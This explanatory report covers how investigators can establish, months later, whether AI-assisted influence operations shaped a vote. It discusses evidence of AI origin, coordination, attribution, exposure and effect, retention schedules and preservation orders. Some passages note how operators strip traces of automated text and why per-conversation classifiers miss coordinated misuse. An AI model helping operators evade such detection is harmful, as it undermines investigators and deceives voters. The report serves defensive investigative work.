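# Investigating AI-Assisted Influence Operations After the Fact

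## What would it take to show, months later, that AI shaped an outcome?

An influence operation is a coordinated effort to sway opinion or a political result while hiding who is behind it. Governments, state media, political activists and hired marketing firms all run them. A typical operation uses social media accounts, news sites or research institutes that look independent of each other but push the same message to the same audience. Many operators now use generative AI for some of the work. Investigators (platform staff, academics, journalists, election officials, prosecutors) often begin only after the vote, when the accounts are gone and someone wants to know whether the operation made a difference.

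Organisations define influence operations slightly differently. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) requires that the people behind the effort hide their identity or intentions. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) uses a wider definition in which concealment is typical but not essential, so a state radio station that distorts the news under its own name could qualify. Meta looks for deception and coordination and disregards content, according to its *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026). Three hundred fake citizens posting true statements would therefore break its rule, but the same rule would not cover one real person posting a falsehood under her own name.

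The basic tool is the persona, an invented identity with a name, photo and history that an operator uses to run an account or sign articles. Anthropic gives the example of an actor who sets up a hundred accounts that seem to belong to ordinary citizens of a country and uses them all to push one political view for a week. Personas can also be professionals. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, covers a Russian and an Iranian operation that relied on invented journalists and a think tank.

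Operators can use AI at almost any stage of an influence operation. Language models write posts and articles, translate them, and rewrite genuine news with a slant, while image generators supply profile photos and illustrations. Operators also use AI to build software. Anthropic found one who had used its model Claude to build dashboards for about a thousand fake accounts, and another whose program requested fabricated news in batches of fifteen headlines, three stories and fifteen image prompts. AI can also help with clerical work. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), a person with links to Chinese law enforcement had ChatGPT edit progress reports on covert campaigns. An AI agent, which is a language model that acts through software in a loop, can read posts and answer them without a person approving each reply.

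### Five claims

"AI shaped the result" sounds like a single claim. An investigator who wants to defend it has to prove at least five:

1. AI origin: an AI system made the material.
2. Coordination: the accounts acted together while posing as independent.
3. Attribution: a named party ran them.
4. Exposure: real people saw the material.
5. Effect: the result would have been different without the operation.

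An invented case helps show the limits of the evidence. An island region holds a referendum on expanding its port, and No wins by 208,000 votes to 202,000. Eight months later, a parliamentary committee asks whether AI decided the vote. By then the *Harbour Courier*, a news site that campaigned for No, is offline, and a social media platform has removed 300 accounts that shared its articles. The investigators have 140 archived *Courier* articles, a student's spreadsheet of the accounts' opening dates and posting times, some hosting records, screenshots of 40 posts, and the opinion polls.

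The best proof of AI origin is a match between a published text and the records of the company whose model wrote it. Anthropic found that a post on the X account of Sputnik Africa, a Russian state outlet, exactly matched text Claude had produced. Outsiders don't have such records and depend on operators' mistakes. Two of the *Courier*'s articles end with a line in which a chatbot offers to make the text angrier. This is a prompt leak, the term for instructions to a language model, or its replies to the operator, left by mistake in published text. The leaks prove AI origin for those two articles and make it likelier for the rest, but a committee that wrote "140 AI articles" would be guessing. Real operations often mix AI-written text with copied material. OpenAI sampled 36 articles on the website of the International Burke Institute, a supposed expert body that operators in Russia promoted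 with ChatGPT-written posts, and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere on the internet. A chatbot's involvement also doesn't prove deceit, since honest newsrooms use chatbots too.

To show coordination, investigators look for behaviour that independent people would hardly ever produce. Anthropic caught one set of supposedly unconnected news sites publishing almost identical articles about Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other. *Human-Centred Risk Mitigation for AI-Mediated Information Manipulation* (2026) groups indicators of coordination into families, including shared content, network links, timing and posting style, and uses them to support a hypothesis that analysts keep revising. In the referendum case, 260 of the 300 accounts opened within the same nine days, and on eleven evenings more than 200 of them posted the same link within four minutes. Committed activists with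 a group chat could manage the link-sharing, so the investigators also need signs of pretence, such as the same face on several profiles or a "local nurse" whose earlier posts were adverts in another language. With both kinds of evidence, the committee can confidently assert coordination, but it still can't tell whether AI was used, because a short script or forty paid students could have done the same.

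Many investigations also end without establishing who gave the orders. The EU's diplomatic service, EEAS (2026), analysed 540 incidents of foreign information manipulation from 2025. It attributed 29% to Russia and 6% to China and left 65% unattributed, although those incidents, too, showed signs of coordination with networks that it links to the two countries. Its analysts use the term "information manipulation set" for the digital footprint of persistent activity that presumably comes from one actor, known or unknown.

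Hosting records lead the committee to a marketing firm abroad, but the firm's client is still unknown. Anthropic reached a similar point when it traced some 70 fabricated news sites to a French advertising agency but could not confirm which customers had commissioned the articles. Evidence of who benefited does not establish who commissioned the work. In a Bangladeshi case, a single operator's fabricated news uniformly favoured the Awami League, a party out of power, yet Anthropic reported no proof that the party had directed or funded it. Payment records or contracts could identify the client, but staff testimony might not, because employees may not know who the client is. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reported that local employees of a sham research centre in Latin America apparently had no idea that they were working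 for Russians.

Nothing so far shows that any voter read the material. View counts are the usual evidence of exposure, but they are unreliable because operators can fake them. Anthropic found a dashboard, belonging to a commercial platform aimed at Malaysia, with a setting for how many artificial views each target should receive. One request was for a million. AI origin doesn't predict audience size either. OpenAI saw some AI-written posts get tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch got almost none, and it thought the popularity of the posting accounts was a more likely explanation than the text. Investigators grade how far material spread with the Breakout Scale, whose six categories start with a single community on a single platform and rise with public exposure. Most of the content in Anthropic's cases drew little or no authentic engagement. However, *OpenAI says Iran,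 Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI placed two operations in categories 4 and 5, the first it considered high-impact.

The committee's 40 screenshots show a total of 310,000 views, so people very probably saw some of the material. Without the platform's own data, the committee cannot tell how many of them lived on the island or could vote, or how many of the views came from the 300 accounts themselves.

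Showing that the operation changed the result means showing what would have happened without it. The result would have flipped if 3,001 No voters had chosen Yes, but the 310,000 views don't show how many people changed their vote. Support for Yes fell two points in the final fortnight, but the Yes campaign's treasurer also resigned over expenses in that fortnight, and the committee has no way to separate the effect of the resignation from any effect of the operation. An actual referendum happens only once, but researchers can run the comparison properly in a simulation. *IO Factory* (2026) compares simulated citizens' reactions on an artificial social platform with matched baselines, and states that the results are not estimates of persuasion in the real world.

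Researchers can sometimes measure an effect short of changed votes. Patrick Warren and Darren Linvill of Clemson University, interviewed in *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026), followed eleven false stories about Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, from a Russian campaign. In the week after a story appeared, it made up on average about 8% of all discussion of Zelenskyy on X. Linvill described this as a change in what people discuss, not in what they think, and argued that it can still matter because politicians may mistake the discussion for public opinion. The committee still could not learn from this finding how anyone voted. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, still sees open questions about whether campaigns of this kind influence public opinion.

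Even if an operation had a proven effect, AI might not be responsible, since the same operation might have done as well with human writers. Anthropic calls the difference that AI adds "uplift" in the hacking section of its report, and divides it into speed, scale and depth. Uplift in production is fairly easy to believe. *Cheap Tricks* (Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, 2025) found that campaigns using AI had become faster and larger. Uplift in results is much harder to show, because it would require comparing the *Courier*'s articles with the ones that forty paid students would have written instead, which nobody has.

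### What changes when the investigation starts late

Investigators watching a live operation can write to a persona and see who answers, note which accounts become active together, and ask the platform to preserve its logs. Eight months later, they have to work from whatever copies someone happened to make. Operators have had time to delete things, and careful ones clean up before they publish. Anthropic describes actors who removed metadata and codenames from files and told the model to strip the marks of automated text. Takedowns, in which a platform or AI company removes a set of accounts it judges to belong to one operation, also remove the operation's public traces. The logs behind the accounts last only as long as the company's retention period, the time it keeps a record before deleting it.

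The surviving evidence is also uneven. AI companies see an operation being built, but Anthropic acknowledges that it can't see what happens once the operation goes live. Social media platforms mostly see the finished posts. Each record is of little use without the other, so an investigator who starts months later has to ask two companies for evidence. Outside archives are uneven too. Of the roughly 43,000 pieces of content that EEAS recorded in 2025, 88% came from X. EEAS attributes this partly to the fake networks there and partly to easier access to data, and adds that most large platforms restrict the data needed to judge the scale of manipulation. Finding most of the surviving evidence on one platform therefore may not mean that most of the operation took place there.

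Hindsight can also mislead the committee, which knows that No won narrowly and may be too quick to blame any operation it finds. Operations turn up around many votes. EEAS lists Russian activity against elections in six countries in 2025 alone, so finding an operation near a surprising result is weak evidence that it caused the result. Had Yes won comfortably, the *Courier* and its 300 accounts would still have existed, but probably no committee would have investigated them. Investigators can partly correct for this by choosing their tests in advance and also running them on innocent accounts. If 300 ordinary islanders' accounts show similar bursts of link-sharing, the bursts are weaker evidence than they seemed.

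Collective fear of influence operations makes this question harder to answer. Thomas Rid, a professor of strategic studies at Johns Hopkins University, told the podcast of Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, that this fear is one reason so many players are in the business. He called it a "weird constructivist feedback loop". A client who believes in the threat is more likely to believe that a contractor's product works.

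Investigating late has one large advantage, because the most revealing evidence often appears last. Internal documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese technology company that seems to have used generative AI to build influence operations in Hong Kong and Taiwan, came to light through a leak in 2025, according to Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025). Researchers who discussed the documents on another Lawfare podcast went back as far as the Hong Kong protests of 2020. Court cases can also bring out new evidence, since prosecutors can compel banks and hosting companies to hand over records that no academic could obtain.

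Reports from AI companies have become another late source, and the evidence in them comes from the operators themselves. *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (Huo, 2026) reported that Russian operatives used ChatGPT to write updates for their bosses, and the updates exposed campaigns that had not previously been labelled Russian. The Chinese progress reports that OpenAI described in February 2026 suggested that an operation against Japan's prime minister went ahead without OpenAI's model after the model refused to help plan it. Such documents can be strong evidence of who ran an operation even if they include none of the material the public saw. They are weaker evidence of whether it succeeded, because people writing to their superiors have reason to exaggerate. Anthropic declined to vouch for the view figures, some in the millions, on the Malaysian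 dashboards.

Suppose that in the ninth month a former employee of the marketing firm sends the committee an invoice for the *Courier*, made out to a shipping company that stood to lose business from the new port. If the invoice is genuine, the committee can name a client as well as a contractor. But the invoice adds nothing to the two articles with proven AI origin or the 40 screenshots, and the committee still cannot know how 3,001 people would otherwise have voted.

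## Which records survive, who holds them, and for how long?

The companies whose services the operation used may still hold evidence beyond the copies the referendum committee already has. Each company deletes records on its own schedule and releases them only to certain people. After eight months, some of the most useful records will be gone, but others will be intact.

Much of the data the committee wants is telemetry, such as IP addresses, devices, login times and payment details. It can tie accounts to each other and to a person. Only the service holds this data, so web archives have no copy.

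AI companies publish the most exact retention schedules. OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* and Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* set out the rules for consumer accounts. OpenAI's developer documentation and Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* cover business customers and the API, through which other companies' software sends requests to a model. Google publishes a default retention period for its Gemini chatbot. Web hosts have no common rule.

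| Holder | What it holds | Retention period | Who can obtain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social platforms | Posts, follower lists, telemetry, moderation records | Varies; X's 2023 privacy policy set a maximum of 18 months for most usage data | Anyone, for live public posts; courts, police and regulators; approved researchers in the EU |
| OpenAI, ChatGPT | Chats, uploaded and generated files | Saved chats until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days; temporary chats up to 30 days | The account holder; courts and police |
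| OpenAI, API | Prompts and responses | Abuse logs up to 30 days by default; no content for approved zero-retention customers | The customer, if it stored them; courts and police |
| Anthropic, consumer chats | Chats, coding sessions | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days; flagged chats up to 2 years, their scores up to 7 | The account holder; courts and police |
| Anthropic, API | Prompts and responses | 30 days by default; the same 2 and 7 years if flagged | The customer, if it stored them; courts and police |
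| Google, Gemini | Chats | 18 months by default; the user can change this | The account holder; courts and police |
| Web hosts | Server logs, customer and payment details | Each company sets its own | The customer; courts and police |
| Domain registrars | Owner's name, contacts, payment details | Some ownership data for at least 15 months after the registrar stops managing the name | Police; others who can show a legitimate interest |
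| Certificate logs | Domain names and certificate dates | No fixed limit in practice | Anyone |
| Web archives | Copies of public pages | Indefinite, unless the archive agrees to remove them | Anyone |
| Researchers | Copied posts, account lists, counts | Depends on ethics rules, contracts and law | Whoever the researchers agree to share with |
| Operators | Drafts, chats, invoices, reports | As long as they choose | Leak, seizure or lawsuit |

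### Social platforms and the shrinking view from outside

When a platform removes an account, the public can no longer see it, but the company usually keeps the data. X's 2023 privacy policy allowed it to keep the email address or phone number behind a suspended account indefinitely, to stop the owner from simply signing up again. Under those terms, a platform would still have most of the login records for the *Courier*'s 300 promoters after eight months. An operator who deletes the accounts before anyone notices them may destroy more of the data. Meta, for instance, warns users that erasing a deleted Facebook account can take up to 90 days, which implies that little remains afterwards.

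Meta's CrowdTangle tool used to show journalists and researchers which public Facebook and Instagram posts were spreading and which pages had shared them. Meta closed it on 14 August 2024, less than three months before a US presidential election. Its replacement, the Meta Content Library, adds useful data such as view counts, but only academics and non-profit researchers can apply for access, which excludes most newsrooms. Posts that disappear from Facebook generally disappear from the library too, so it is a poor tool for studying a network after its removal.

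Twitter once let academics search its full archive for free. X ended that in 2023, and the cheapest of its new enterprise packages reportedly cost $42,000 a month. That same year, Reddit cut off Pushshift, an archive of Reddit posts that many researchers depended on.

Some researchers have found ways to work without a full set of posts. Warren, one of the Clemson researchers who measured the false Zelenskyy stories, explained their method in an interview published by Jackson and Hendrix. Commercial "social listening" services will count the posts that contain given words even when they won't provide the posts themselves. The team counted posts that mentioned Zelenskyy, then posts that mentioned both Zelenskyy and a word such as "yacht", and watched how the share changed once the yacht story appeared. The share had been basically zero in the weeks before. They also read a large sample in full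 to check for anything odd.

Anyone with a subscription could repeat this search months later, but it works only if the story contains a rare word. The referendum committee would be searching for "port", a word many islanders were already typing. The counts may also omit accounts the platform has since removed, depending on when the service collected its data.

### Article 40

The EU has tried to restore access by law. Article 40 of its Digital Services Act entitles researchers, including those at non-profits, to data that is already public on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Researchers who pass a vetting process can also request these services' internal data, which may include records of which users saw a post. Such records are direct evidence of exposure, usually the claim that outsiders can support least.

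A vetted researcher applies for data through the regulator in the platform's home country, which for many of the largest platforms is Ireland. She must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose her funding and show that she can keep the data safe. She must explain why she needs the data to study a "systemic risk" in the EU, a category that includes harm to elections. If the regulator agrees, it sends the platform a formal request with a deadline. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes, either because it doesn't have the data or because releasing it would endanger security or trade secrets.

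The detailed rules for vetted access took effect only on 29 October 2025, so they have little track record. The first enforcement cases concerned access to public data. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made it too burdensome for researchers to request this data. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access.

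Article 40 provides a right to see data but doesn't require platforms to keep it, which is a problem for an investigation that starts late. A platform can legitimately answer that it no longer has the data, and the logs continue to age while a regulator considers the application. The referendum committee also couldn't apply in its own name. It would need a university partner, and the island would have to be in the EU.

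### Stopping the clock

Regulators can order a company to preserve records it might otherwise delete. On 5 December 2024, eleven days after the first round of Romania's presidential election, the European Commission ordered TikTok to preserve data on risks its service could pose to elections and civic debate in the EU. A court annulled the election the next day. The order included internal documents, such as those on the design of TikTok's recommendation system and its handling of coordinated manipulation. It covered every national election in the EU from 24 November 2024 to 31 March 2025.

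The Commission received no data under the order, and said it had not yet decided whether TikTok had broken any rule. Twelve days later it opened formal proceedings. The order's main merit as a model for other investigations is that the Commission issued it early and required TikTok only to keep files, which is much less contentious than handing them over. The order also covered votes that had not yet happened. By including internal documents, the Commission protected material that a request about suspicious accounts alone would have missed.

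Criminal investigators have similar tools with shorter limits. In the United States, a government request under the Stored Communications Act requires a provider to preserve its existing records for 90 days, and officials can renew the request for another 90 while they seek a warrant or court order. EU rules on electronic evidence, which have applied since August 2026, let judicial authorities order a provider to preserve data for 60 days, with a possible 30-day extension. A parliamentary committee usually has neither power, but it can ask a prosecutor or regulator to act, or ask the platform to preserve records voluntarily. A preservation request or order made in month eight will protect only the records the platform still has.

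### What platforms release after a takedown

Twitter used to give outsiders the material it removed. In October 2018 it published more than ten million tweets from Russian and Iranian operations. In the public files, it replaced the names of smaller accounts with codes to limit the harm to any real person it had mistaken for part of an operation.

DiResta (2026), in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research is Good Again*, describes a late example from her time at the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research centre that has since closed. On 26 October 2022, the day before Elon Musk bought the company, Twitter gave six datasets to a consortium of outside researchers. The datasets contained the posts of six fake networks aimed at the US midterm elections. Twitter had connected three of the networks to China and three to Iran. On 1 November the Observatory and the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic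 Research Lab published an analysis finding that most of the networks had reached hardly anyone.

Those files let outsiders test a platform's account of events. Only Twitter could see the IP addresses and login patterns, which might show that a network was working from China but not who ran it. Outside researchers could follow the same network onto other platforms. According to DiResta, their findings sometimes supported the platform's description and sometimes didn't. The Observatory published more than 70 analyses of takedowns and coordinated operations between 2019 and 2024.

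Meta has published less content but many leads. Stanford FSI's *How Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior continues on Social Platforms* describes a public repository of Meta's "threat indicators", which investigators can search for elsewhere. One Meta report listed 42 further web domains linked to Doppelganger, a persistent Russia-linked operation. In November 2023, Meta named X accounts that it tied to influence networks. By mid-February 2024, X had removed only one account from the network that Meta attributed to Russia, so the others stayed public for months and any researcher could have copied them.

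In late August 2026, X reported a bot farm of about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts, 200 of which had posted about electricity prices and data centres, but it released no dataset. *X reveals foreign adversary behind fake accounts disseminating anti-data center messaging* (Nitzberg, 2026) reports that X said these posts could manipulate the debate over US AI and energy policy. X showed a few sample posts but did not list the accounts, according to Engadget's *X claims it found a Chinese bot farm*. TNW's *X said Chinese bots fuelled the data centre backlash. A researcher checked* adds that X named no operators, gave no figures for reach and did not say what the other accounts were doing.

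One outsider, Linvill, could check the claim only because a Clemson platform that X didn't control keeps data from suspended X accounts. Linvill searched it for an obscure hashtag visible in X's screenshots, "capacityauction", and found 90 posts, all from January. Linvill identified at least 59 of the accounts. Each had posted two or three times before X suspended it, and none had any engagement. TNW had not reviewed Linvill's spreadsheet, and the search would miss any account that never used the hashtag. Still, it gave the public a date and a scale for part of the operation, neither of which X had supplied seven months after the posts appeared.

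The October announcement gave even less detail. On 14 October, less than three weeks before the midterms, X said it had suspended more than 13,000 accounts in three suspected operations linked to Iran, Russia and China. X said the accounts targeted candidates "across the political spectrum", according to an Al Jazeera report republished by Dominican Republic Post as *X suspends 13,000 accounts, alleging foreign influence ahead of US midterms* (2026). Sunil (2026), in *X suspends 13,000 accounts linked to alleged foreign influence operations*, noted that X didn't say how many accounts were linked to each country. Neither report mentions an account list or a dataset. Without one, an investigator looking into a midterm race can't tell whether any of the suspended accounts took part in it.

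### What AI companies keep

ChatGPT and Claude both keep ordinary conversations until the user deletes them, and both companies then remove the conversation from their systems within 30 days. OpenAI makes exceptions for security and legal obligations, and for chats it has already separated from the account. If the person who wrote the *Courier*'s articles used a consumer account and never deleted the chats, the whole series of drafts may still exist. If he deleted them on the night of the vote, they were very probably gone a month later.

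Operators who delete their chats can overlook saved files. In ChatGPT, deleting a chat does not delete an image or document that the user saved separately to the account's library, so a persona's profile photo could survive after the conversation that produced it is deleted.

Anthropic and OpenAI delete API prompts and responses sooner, after about 30 days by default, so an operation that wrote its posts through its own software may leave no such records by the second month. Some API features keep records longer. Transcripts of Anthropic's hosted AI agents persist until the customer deletes them, according to its *API and data retention*, and OpenAI stores the working state of agents on the same terms. An operator who uses a hosted agent may therefore leave records that last longer than those of one who only requests text.

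Video leaves a shorter-lived record. OpenAI shut down its video API on 24 September 2026. Its rules published before then gave customers 48 hours to download a video, and OpenAI kept a copy for another 30 days to monitor for abuse. On that schedule, its routine copies of the last videos expired in late October.

Retention periods change if a company's safety system flags the material. Anthropic keeps flagged prompts and responses for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven. While the text survives, an investigator with legal authority could match it against a published article. After that, only the scores may remain, and the investigator could learn from them that the system flagged a chat but not what the chat contained. OpenAI gives no fixed period for chats it holds for security reasons.

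Flagging will probably miss some relevant conversations. A classifier that checks conversations one at a time is unlikely to flag one that produces a single article against a port expansion, because the article looks like ordinary campaigning. The abuse is that 300 accounts under false names shared it, and the AI company may never see those accounts.

Companies also keep some text after cutting its link to the user. Anthropic may hold chats for up to five years in de-identified form if the user has agreed to their use in training. If human reviewers had read a Gemini conversation, Google (2025) kept it for up to three years, separately from the user's account, even if the user deleted the activity. In principle, a company could search this text for a published article, and a match might prove that the article was AI-generated. The match would do little for attribution, because the company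 would no longer know whose chat it was.

When OpenAI grants a customer "zero data retention", it agrees not to keep prompts and responses, but it classes account details, usage statistics and billing information separately from that content. An investigator could therefore find out who paid for an account without being able to read anything it produced.

Anthropic and OpenAI disagree about how far zero retention should go. Since June 2026, under its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, Anthropic has kept all prompts and responses from its most capable class of models for 30 days, even for customers with zero-retention agreements. Its reason is that some misuse, including state-sponsored espionage, shows up only across many requests. Anthropic also records each time a reviewer opens a conversation, in a log that the reviewer can't alter. This log could later help show who handled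 the evidence.

OpenAI chose to keep the promise of zero retention. Its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previews a system in which automated checks look for patterns across related requests while the content stays in storage the customer controls, or under encryption keys the customer holds. OpenAI's staff receive only the type of activity and its severity, unless the customer chooses to share more. This is a reasonable way to protect a hospital's data, but if the customer is running the influence operation, the customer decides whether the evidence survives. OpenAI requires customers to get approval for zero retention, which should keep out most small propaganda shops.

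None of these rules apply when an operator runs an open-weight model (one whose files anyone can download and use) on his own computer, where no company logs the use.

### A court overrides the delete button

The strongest evidence that a court can interrupt these schedules comes from a copyright dispute. The New York Times sued OpenAI in late 2023, and the news organisations in the case wanted to search ChatGPT's output logs for copies of their articles. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate" all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even where a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law might require it (*In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig*, 2025). Within days, she denied OpenAI's request to reconsider, according to Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights*.

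The order applied only from that day forward, so it did not preserve conversations OpenAI had already deleted. OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) explains that the order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT and ordinary API customers. It did not cover the Enterprise and Edu versions, or API customers with zero retention, whose content OpenAI never stored.

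OpenAI's duty to keep new data ended on 26 September 2025, and on 9 October the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York approved the *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). The data already set aside did not go back on the deletion schedule. Willison (2025) noted that OpenAI also had to keep data from accounts the Times had flagged. OpenAI described the data remaining in October 2025 as limited, dating from April to September of that year and excluding conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. It kept this data in a separate system, where only a small legal and security team could use it, and only to meet legal obligations.

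OpenAI may still have a copy of ChatGPT conversations that an operation deleted in June 2025, but probably not of those deleted in June 2026. An election committee can't get the 2025 conversations just by asking, because OpenAI is holding them for a different lawsuit and has resisted giving them even to the plaintiffs.

In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million output logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). In July the plaintiffs asked for sanctions, accusing OpenAI of deleting conversation logs and concealing for two years that it had tools to search them, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. O'Brien and Noveck (2026), in *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*, quoted the plaintiffs' lawyer accusing the company of "hiding and destroying evidence". These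 are one side's allegations. Still, major news companies have spent years arguing over what an AI company holds, even with a federal judge's orders, so a regional committee should expect a slow answer to a letter.

### The duty to delete

OpenAI objected to the order on privacy grounds, and the objection has merit. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation lets an organisation keep personal data only as long as its purpose requires, and gives people a right to have their data erased. A fake persona has no such right, but the islander who argued with the "local nurse" under a post does, and so does the person operating the persona, whose IP address counts as personal data. When the data is collected, nobody knows for certain which accounts are fake.

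The regulation has exceptions for legal obligations, for legal claims, and for research or archiving where erasure would seriously impair the work. It also allows restriction, in which an organisation keeps the data but can use it for almost nothing. These provisions help an investigator who has already begun much more than they help a platform that has to decide, in the week after a vote, whether to keep millions of people's records in case someone asks for them.

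Contracts can limit data retention more strictly than the law does. Twitter's developer rules required anyone who had collected posts through its API to make reasonable efforts to delete those that Twitter later removed, including posts from suspended accounts. A researcher who followed the rules strictly would have had to delete an influence network's posts just when Twitter confirmed that the network was fake.

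Narrow requests ease the conflict. Wang's order covered the deleted chats of vast numbers of people who had no part in the lawsuit. The referendum committee could ask for 300 named accounts over the four months of the campaign, limited to login times, IP addresses and linked accounts, with a fixed date for deletion. A privacy regulator would find such a request much easier to accept, but the committee would have to know early which accounts matter.

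### The website's paper trail

The *Courier* was a website, and websites leave records in more places than social media accounts do. A web host has the customer's name and payment details, as well as server logs showing who logged in to edit the site and who visited it. Hosts often keep these logs for only weeks, but they keep invoices much longer because tax and accounting laws commonly require businesses to keep them for six to ten years. Eight months on, the committee is much more likely to learn who paid for the server than how many islanders read the site.

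The registrar that sold the domain name holds similar details about its owner. Anyone could once look these up, but since 2018 registrars have hidden most personal names to comply with European privacy law. ICANN, the body that coordinates domain names, requires registrars to keep some of this data for at least 15 months after they stop managing a name. An EU cybersecurity law also requires registrars to respond within 72 hours to justified requests from people with a legitimate interest. The name they provide may be false or belong to a privacy service, but even a false name can help link the site to others that use it.

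Certificate logs are public and hard to erase. A site needs a digital certificate to offer an encrypted connection, and the rules for browsers such as Chrome call for the issuer to record it in public logs that allow additions but no edits. Each entry shows the domain names the certificate covers and the dates it is valid. Certificates last for months at most, so a run of renewals shows roughly how long someone kept the site going. A certificate issued nine weeks before the campaign would suggest that somebody prepared the *Courier* in advance. One certificate sometimes covers several domains, which can reveal related sites that nobody had connected.

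Certificate transparency logs don't record what a site published or who ran it. Hosting companies often put unrelated customers on one certificate, so a shared certificate is a lead that needs checking. A certificate that covers every subdomain at once doesn't list their individual names.

The committee depends on web archives for the articles themselves. The largest, the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, saves public pages when its crawler visits them or when someone asks it to. Each copy has a timestamp, which proves that the page existed by then but doesn't show when the author published it. An article first captured in the final week may have been online for a month. An operator can also rewrite a headline and change it back between captures without leaving a trace in the archive.

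An archived page can also mislead, because the archive may have saved its text and pictures on different days. Archives rarely capture content that requires a login, loads as the reader scrolls, or plays as video, so they miss much of social media. Site owners can ask archives to remove old copies. Some platforms now block archives, and Reddit said in August 2025 that it would block the Wayback Machine from most of its pages.

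The 140 surviving *Courier* articles may therefore be all of its output or a small part of it. They are probably the ones somebody thought worth saving, which tend to be the angriest. If the committee counts how many of them attack the port, the result may reflect which articles people chose to save rather than what the *Courier* usually published.

### Private copies

Researchers' own collections fill some of these gaps, and Clemson's store of suspended accounts shows how much can depend on a single collection. But these collections reflect what the researcher was interested in at the time. The student who recorded when the *Courier*'s 300 promoter accounts were opened and when they posted didn't save the posts, presumably because she was studying timing. Her spreadsheet is strong evidence that the accounts were coordinated, but it doesn't show what they wrote. If the committee wants to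 rely on it, it should ask her for the original file and her notes on how she chose the accounts now, before she graduates and loses her university storage.

Operators often hold the fullest record, including drafts, the client's instructions, and the list of accounts with their passwords. They may also have their chat histories, since a consumer chatbot account keeps saved conversations until the user deletes them. Police who seize a laptop that is still logged in could read months of full conversations, long after the AI company has discarded its API logs. The committee has no power to seize anything and the marketing firm is abroad, so its realistic hope is to find a former employee who kept copies.

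## What do deleted, suspended and silent accounts prove?

The referendum committee knows that the platform removed the *Courier*'s 300 promoters, but many investigators start with less. They find that, say, a third of the accounts that looked odd during a campaign have gone, and they have to work out why. An operator may have deleted the accounts to hide the operation, or the platform may have removed them. Some owners may just have lost interest in politics after the vote.

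### What an outsider sees

An account can disappear or go quiet in at least six ways, and several of them look alike.

| What happened | What an outsider sees | What it can look like |
|---|---|---|
| The owner deleted the account | A notice that the account doesn't exist | A renamed account, looked up under its old name |
| The platform suspended it | A suspension notice on the website; often just a gap in data collected by software | A deletion |
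| The owner made it private | A profile with hidden posts; a gap in data collected by software | A deletion |
| The owner wiped the posts | A live profile with few posts | An account that rarely posted |
| The owner renamed and reused it | Nothing under the old name, a live stranger under the new one | A deletion, plus an unrelated account |
| The owner stopped posting | An intact profile whose last post is old | A holiday, an illness, boredom |

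Researchers who check thousands of accounts use software that queries the platform's API, which often returns less detail than the website shows. Bastos (2021), in *This Account Doesn't Exist*, found that Twitter's API did not reveal whether an account's owner had deleted it or made it private, or whether Twitter had suspended it. Looking up the missing accounts on the website showed that Twitter had suspended 36,159 of 155,157. The cause remained unclear for the rest.

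Platforms suspend accounts and owners delete them, but neither action proves deceit. Twitter suspended @ivotestay and @ivoteleave, which Bastos lists as official campaign accounts in the Brexit referendum. They had posted 15,928 and 11,647 tweets in 13 days, so Twitter seems more likely to have suspended them for spam than for hiding who ran them.

Renaming an account can mislead an investigator who saved only account names. A platform gives each account a permanent ID number, so a saved number will still lead to the account after the owner has changed its name, photo and subject. *Misleading Repurposing on Twitter* (2020) defines misleading repurposing as changing an account so much that it represents a new identity or purpose, while misleading the public about its history. The definition also covers harmless cases, such as a cat video page that becomes a fitness page and keeps its followers.

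If an account's total number of posts falls between two recorded counts, some posts were deleted. This method misses deletions that are offset by new posts. *How Twitter Data Sampling Biases U.S. Voter Behavior Characterizations* (2020) treated a drop of 100 or more as abnormal over about three months of data, since ordinary users deleted 7 to 11 tweets a week. *The Manufacture of Partisan Echo Chambers by Follow Train Abuse on Twitter* (2020) found that "conductors", the accounts that ran schemes in which partisans followed each other to gain followers, deleted at least 420 tweets a day on average, compared with 1 to 1.6 for typical users. Anyone who visited a conductor's profile later would have seen an active account with a modest number of posts.

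Silence is the weakest of these signs, because most people stop posting at some point. Accounts can also be silent before an operation. Romanian intelligence, for example, said that dormant TikTok accounts became active shortly before the country's 2024 vote.

### The Brexit accounts

The idea that disappearance is a sign of manipulation owes much to research on Britain's 2016 vote to leave the EU. In *The Brexit Botnet and User-Generated Hyperpartisan News*, Bastos and Mercea (2019) monitored 39 referendum hashtags on Twitter in real time and analysed about 10 million tweets by more than 800,000 users, from roughly two weeks before the vote to two weeks after it. To separate bots from busy humans, they used signs such as the ratio of retweets to original tweets, the age of the account and the absence of location data. They identified 13,493 bot-like accounts that disappeared shortly after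 the ballot. These accounts were good at quickly starting small and medium-sized waves of retweets, and they seemed to specialise, with some groups copying real users and others copying other bots.

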